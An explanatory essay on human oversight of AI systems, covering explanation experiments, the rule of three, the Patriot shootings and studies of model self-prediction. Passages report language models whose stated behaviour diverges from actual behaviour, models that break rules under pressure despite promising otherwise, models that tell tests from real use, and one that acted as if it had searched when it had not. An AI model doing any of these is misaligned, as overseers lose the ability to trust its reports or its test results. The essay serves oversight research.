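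The first group saw only the AI's advice. The second also had a dashboard that showed how a factor such as income affected decisions in general, which factors mattered most for this applicant, what steps led to the decision, what smallest change would reverse it, and what the AI would decide if they altered the application. These five kinds of explanation cover most of the questions an operator might ask an idle system. The third group got the same explanations in a conversation, by choosing questions from buttons and menus. The fourth had a similar conversation that steered them towards the three factors they had used for their own first answer. The fifth could type any question to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.

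| Group | Final answers that agreed with the AI | Right advice accepted after a wrong first answer | Right first answer kept against wrong advice | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Conversation with buttons | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Conversation about own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
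| GPT-4 assistant | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI more and made them less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The GPT-4 group kept their correct answers least often, only 11% of the time. Only the conversation with buttons significantly increased acceptance of correct advice compared with seeing advice alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% they would have got by copying the AI.

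The statistical tests don't support the abstract's claim that the conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two conversations that used buttons. General trust and the AI's perceived reliability did not differ significantly between the groups either. The dashboard and the button conversations made the AI seem more understandable and predictable than advice alone, but the conversations did no better than the dashboard. In this experiment, being able to ask questions increased reliance on the AI without measurably improving understanding or general trust.

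He and colleagues also compared the three factors each person considered most important with those that mattered most to the AI. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the AI's significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. He and colleagues interpret this as worse understanding. People could also have known what the AI was using and disagreed with it, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the GPT-4 group accepted nearly nine in ten of the AI's answers.

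The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. Most people think they know how a zip fastener works until someone asks them to explain it. A smooth conversation about a loan decision could create the same feeling. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't measure the illusion directly. That would have required asking people to predict the AI's decisions on new applicants and comparing their scores with their confidence.

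The fourth group's result counts against the idea that committing to an answer first makes questions more useful. Those participants stated their own reasons and then saw how these compared with the AI's, but they did not do significantly better than people who had the ordinary conversation. However, giving your own reasons differs from predicting what a system will do and then asking it. A loan officer who gives their own reasons for rejecting an applicant has not said what they expect the AI to decide, so the AI's answer can't show them that their understanding of the AI is wrong.

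There are other reasons not to treat this experiment as a test of the quiet-period proposal. Participants asked about the case they were deciding, so a persuasive answer could immediately change their decision, whereas an operator in a quiet hour has no such decision to make. Participants also weren't told whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't learn which explanations tended to accompany mistakes. With ten applicants and an AI that was right 70% of the time, they would have seen only about three wrong answers. The explanations also stayed on the screen throughout, whereas the proposal is about how people perform later, when they can't ask.

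An earlier assistant, TalkToModel, had more favourable results. He and colleagues report that most participants in its trial preferred it to the alternative and that it improved their performance. Preference is weak evidence, since people can enjoy a conversation that makes them over-rely on the system. The improved performance is stronger evidence, but He and colleagues' own experiment suggests that letting people ask questions doesn't reliably produce such gains.

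Working through a system's proposals can reduce trust that the system deserves. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports on an AI that suggested trajectories for a mission. Showing people the information behind the suggestions increased their workload but made them less likely to over-rely on the AI, and the team did better when the AI was unreliable. When the AI was always right, letting people interact more with the suggested solution increased workload, reduced trust and left them with a poorer shared picture of the situation, but the extra interaction seemed to help them adjust their trust when the AI was unreliable.

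The extra workload would matter less in a quiet period, but the loss of deserved trust might remain. Someone who spends an hour looking for faults in a system that has very few may end up trusting it less than its record justifies.

### An experiment that would test it

Barber and colleagues have proposed an experiment close to what is needed. It would use a system that helps the US Air Force defend against small drones by suggesting what to do about each one. The system doesn't tell operators why a particular response is unavailable. In some conditions it may also act on its own, which can confuse operators who don't know what those conditions are. Operators could ask in advance why responses become unavailable and when the system may act on its own.

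The proposed experiment has six groups, which receive extra explanations at different times. Training happens once, and the other three phases repeat over several missions.

| Group | Training | Briefing | During the mission | Debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
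| 6 | No | No | No | No |

Comparing groups 3 and 6 would test displaced transparency as a whole, because group 3 gets explanations at all times except during the mission. Comparing groups 3 and 5 would show whether explanations during the mission add anything for people who get all the others. The design is a weaker test of which phase matters. If a briefing and a debriefing teach much the same things, removing either one would make little difference, even if each would have helped on its own.

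Operators can't do the job without some information about what the system is doing, so the researchers can't withhold all of it from any group. Barber and colleagues suggest varying what people learn about the principles behind the system's decisions and leaving the basic display unchanged.

Comparing the six groups can't show whether questioning the system helps. To test that, the researchers could add one group that questions the system during lulls and another that reads the same questions and answers without choosing them. Both groups would later face a failure that nobody had asked about, with the explanations switched off, and predict what the system would do before it acted. If they performed equally well, any benefit would come from the information rather than from choosing the questions, and a good briefing could replace the conversation. Half of each group should work with a less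 reliable version of the system. If the questions and answers had helped people judge its reliability, that half would trust it less.

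## What can questions put to an idle system fail to show?

Questions put to an idle system can miss rare failures and failures that happen only in a crisis. The answers may not match what the system does, or may stop being true after a software update. The person asking may also be too sleepy, or too sure of the answer, to notice a problem. Each of these objections has a reasonable reply, but most involve more work than asking questions.

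### Sixty cases without a surprise

Suppose the operator of the blood-delivery drone predicts its behaviour in 60 cases and is right every time. The drone could still behave unexpectedly in as many as 5% of cases. That limit comes from the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons at a time when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

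The rule comes from the chance of seeing *n* cases in a row without a surprise, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the surprise rate is *p*. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 60 cases, the limit is 4.9%. For any *n* above 30, 3/*n* is a good approximation because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 cases without a surprise, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

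The rule assumes that the operator notices every surprise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the drone's operator notices only 40% of its failures, the limit after 60 clean cases rises from 5% to 12.5% (5% divided by 0.4). The rule also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the situations the drone will meet, but the questions an operator thinks up are not a random sample.

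But choosing the questions can be an advantage. An operator who suspects that the planner handles old forecasts badly can find the problem with one question, while random sampling might take hundreds. Random sampling is mainly useful for finding failures that nobody suspects. One answer can also cover many cases. An operator who learns that the drone will fly with any forecast less than six hours old can predict what it will do whenever the forecast feed fails.

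Developers can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure before they have seen it. A language model may respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so a prompt that has produced only safe responses may eventually produce a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of such a response for each prompt in a small set. They then measured how quickly the highest probabilities rose as the number of prompts grew, and extended the trend to a much larger set. Using 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for help making dangerous chemicals. That margin is wide, but the forecasts give developers some warning that a count of zero failures doesn't. The method assumes that both sets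 of prompts come from the same source, so developers can't use it to forecast behaviour in a crisis from tests in calm conditions.

### Calm and crisis

Suppose a system fails in 1% of quiet cases and 20% of crisis cases. An operator who tests it on 60 quiet cases has a 55% chance (0.99 to the power of 60) of seeing no failures. The operator could then correctly apply the rule of three and conclude that the failure rate is at most 5%, but the rate in a crisis would be four times that. Even 10,000 quiet cases would only give a better estimate of the 1% rate, while 14 crisis cases would have a 96% chance of including at least one failure.

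Paul Scharre, who led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, gave a similar warning about nuclear early-warning systems in a 2025 debate, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. He said that an AI might make accurate predictions in peacetime and then fail when a crisis created conditions outside its training data. By then, people might have stopped checking it because of its good record. His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, argued that AI could give leaders more time to decide, which matters because a missile takes at most half an hour to arrive. She may be right, but nobody has data from a nuclear war for testing such a system. Scharre also said that AI can't respond flexibly to new conditions, but his warning doesn't depend on that claim. Even if a system would cope well in a crisis, its peacetime record can't show that it will.

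*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because an attack with only five missiles seemed unlikely and because he knew the system was new and relatively untested. If he had spent months getting sensible answers from it, he might have given the second reason less weight, although the alarm would still have been false.

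### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US units operating the Patriot air-defence system fired on 11 targets, including two friendly aircraft, and three aircrew died. Patriot had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide.

The psychologist John Hawley investigated the human causes of the shootings for the US Army Research Laboratory. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected, but operators' training never included this information. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its units developed a culture of "trusting the system without question". An Army board of inquiry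 criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for people with such limited training.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the second shooting happened despite a new precaution. Commanders had ordered launchers to stay on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. When a possible missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them. But Patriot was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was available. The officer either didn't know it would or forgot under pressure. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He concludes that operators need deep expertise, which they develop through practice on difficult cases.

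The Patriot case only partly supports the objection. The crews' confidence came largely from an earlier war rather than from quiet periods, and tests had already revealed the fault. If operators had been able to ask when Patriot misclassifies aircraft, and had received an answer based on those tests, they would have learned about the fault, which they badly needed to know. Asking what happens when a launcher leaves standby in automatic mode might have been equally useful.

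However, teaching people to ask questions isn't enough. After 2003, the Army taught trainees to query Patriot to confirm or reject its identification of a target, but didn't make the training much longer. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events didn't follow the script. The trainees were learning to question the system about a target in front of them, which is different from exploring its limits in advance.

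In response to the whole objection, operators can use quiet periods to ask what the system would do under attack or with half its sensors missing, then simulate those conditions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". But extreme situations, where operators most need to step in, are hard to simulate well.

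### When actions don't match answers

A system's answer to a "what if" question can be wrong even when the system is working normally. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models to predict their own behavior, such as how often they would abandon a right answer when a user pushed back, and compared the predictions with what the models did. Across nine sets of tests, the average correlation was just 0.04.

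The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models had the exact test questions. But it was 0.28 when they used the same questions to predict what capable AI agents in general would do, so the improvement probably didn't come from self-knowledge. The models' predictions of their own harmful behaviour were also about 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models under pressure. The researchers gave three models the same role, rules and memories, and asked each how it would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. All three answered that they would follow the policy. The researchers then gave them a decision to make, in some cases adding an urgent deadline or a demanding manager, and challenged each choice. The models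 differed in how often they followed the rules, although their earlier answers had been almost the same.

Language models can predict their own behaviour to some extent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Laine and colleagues, who found that several models did this moderately well. It also cites Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict those same models' behaviour. But an operator can't tell from an answer alone whether it is accurate. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model to predict itself changed how it behaved.

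A simulated run is stronger evidence than an answer because it records an action, but the simulation has to resemble real use. When Blandfort and Pawar ran models through newly invented scenarios, the results correlated with behaviour in the original tests at only 0.14 on average. The method worked much better for tests of whether an AI agent would act against the organisation using it, where the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.19 for asking directly. A drone that answers "what if" questions by running its own planner avoids part of this problem.

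Some language models can also tell tests from real use, so good behaviour in a simulation may not carry over. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge transcripts. The models could pick out the test from a random pair of one test and one real conversation about 76% to 89% of the time. The researchers did not measure whether models act on this ability.

### After an update

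An operator's knowledge of a system can go out of date without the operator noticing. If an update changes the drone's age limit for forecasts from six hours to twelve, an operator who learned the old limit will confidently give the wrong one. The 60 clean cases also came from the old version, so strictly the operator has none for the new one, although the old results are still informative if the update was small.

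Asking an AI agent the same questions again may not reveal that its behaviour has changed. Organisations often replace the language model behind an agent, keep its instructions and memory, and expect it to behave as before. Kang and colleagues found that some replacements changed behaviour significantly and others didn't, depending on the old and new models. Every model promised to follow the rules, so an operator who relied on those promises would have concluded each time that nothing had changed.

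Behaviour can also shift between major updates. OpenAI researchers tracked several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the typical variation in these rates while a single model was in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may have caused some of this variation, and users wouldn't usually know about those changes. A system that keeps learning from its work is even harder to follow, because its behaviour can change without any update to prompt a new check.

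A good record makes this problem manageable. An operator who has recorded past cases and results can rerun them to see what has changed, which is often quicker than relearning the system from scratch. The record needs to include what the system did as well as its answers.

### The person asking

Operators have the most time for questions when little is happening, but they may also be less alert then. For *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators*, Jensen (2015) spent nine shifts in a nuclear power plant's control room and had reactor operators rate their alertness and workload every 20 minutes. The 19 lowest of the 560 alertness ratings all came at 3 a.m. or later on the night shift, and 17 of them followed 20 minutes of low workload. Jensen observed that the operators who gave these ratings were struggling to stay awake.

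The study covered one plant and relied on self-ratings. Low workload also wasn't always a problem, since operators tended to feel slightly more alert when they had less to do during the first half of the day shift. The results are mainly a reason not to plan demanding sessions for the early morning.

Jensen recommends keeping operators busy, and questioning the system could be one way. But nobody in the study tried this, and it could distract operators from watching the system. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator absorbed in a hypothetical case when that minute began would lose time switching back. A second person should therefore keep watch during a session, which adds to its cost.

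Operators are also likely to ask about what they already expect. Hawley points out that people who are unfamiliar with a system's new functions often "don't know what they don't know". A drone operator who worries about the weather might ask 50 questions about wind and never ask what the drone would do if there were a truck on its landing site.

Colleagues may not fill these gaps if they share the same assumptions. Patriot's users believed it would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and discussing it with one another would probably have reinforced the mistake. Team members can reduce this risk by each writing down their predictions before they talk, and by exchanging questions with another team. Both take little effort, but two teams with the same training may still have the same blind spots.

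### Remedies and their costs

Many of these problems become smaller if operators don't rely only on cases they invent themselves.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past incidents | Whether the system still fails in situations that have already caused trouble | Keeping the original data and rebuilding the conditions in a simulator |
| Draw cases at random from logs | Common failures that nobody suspected, and roughly how often they happen | Judging many routine cases to find a few failures |
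| Include known failures | Whether the operator notices when the system is wrong | Having specialists collect failures and replace those that operators remember |
| Repeat cases after updates | What an update has changed | Computer and staff time after every update |

Random cases are better than past failures for estimating how often something will go wrong. Williams and colleagues took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations from before a new model's release, had the new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. They then compared the results with the model's behaviour in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, their method gave the right direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. They did this analysis after the models' release, but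 for the newest model they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes. Past incidents are still useful for checking whether developers have fixed a particular dangerous fault.

If one logged case in 100 comes from a crisis, a random sample of 60 cases has a 55% chance of including none. An operator could instead draw 30 cases from calm periods and 30 from crises. If the system fails in 20% of crisis cases, those 30 would almost certainly include a failure. However, someone would first have to label which logged cases came from crises, and a new system may not have logged any.

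Replaying cases realistically can take a lot of resources. Williams and colleagues found that their largest prediction errors came mostly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Their worst error was underestimating how often a model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. This was 21 times as common as they had predicted. A drone simulator that left out gusts around a clinic's roof could be wrong by a similar amount.

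Adding known failures to a session tests the operator as well as the system. If someone adds ten and the operator notices only four, 60 cases with no other failures noticed support only a weaker upper limit of 12.5% on the system's failure rate. But a session full of failures could make a good system seem unreliable, so the organiser should tell operators afterwards which failures were added and how often such failures happen in real use.

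Repeating the cases is simple but takes time. If each one takes three minutes, 60 take three hours, and with monthly updates each operator would spend 36 hours a year on them. A computer could save most of that time by running all the cases and passing on only those in which the system's actions had changed. Operators would still need to study those cases and predict some new ones, because otherwise their mental models would still match the old version.
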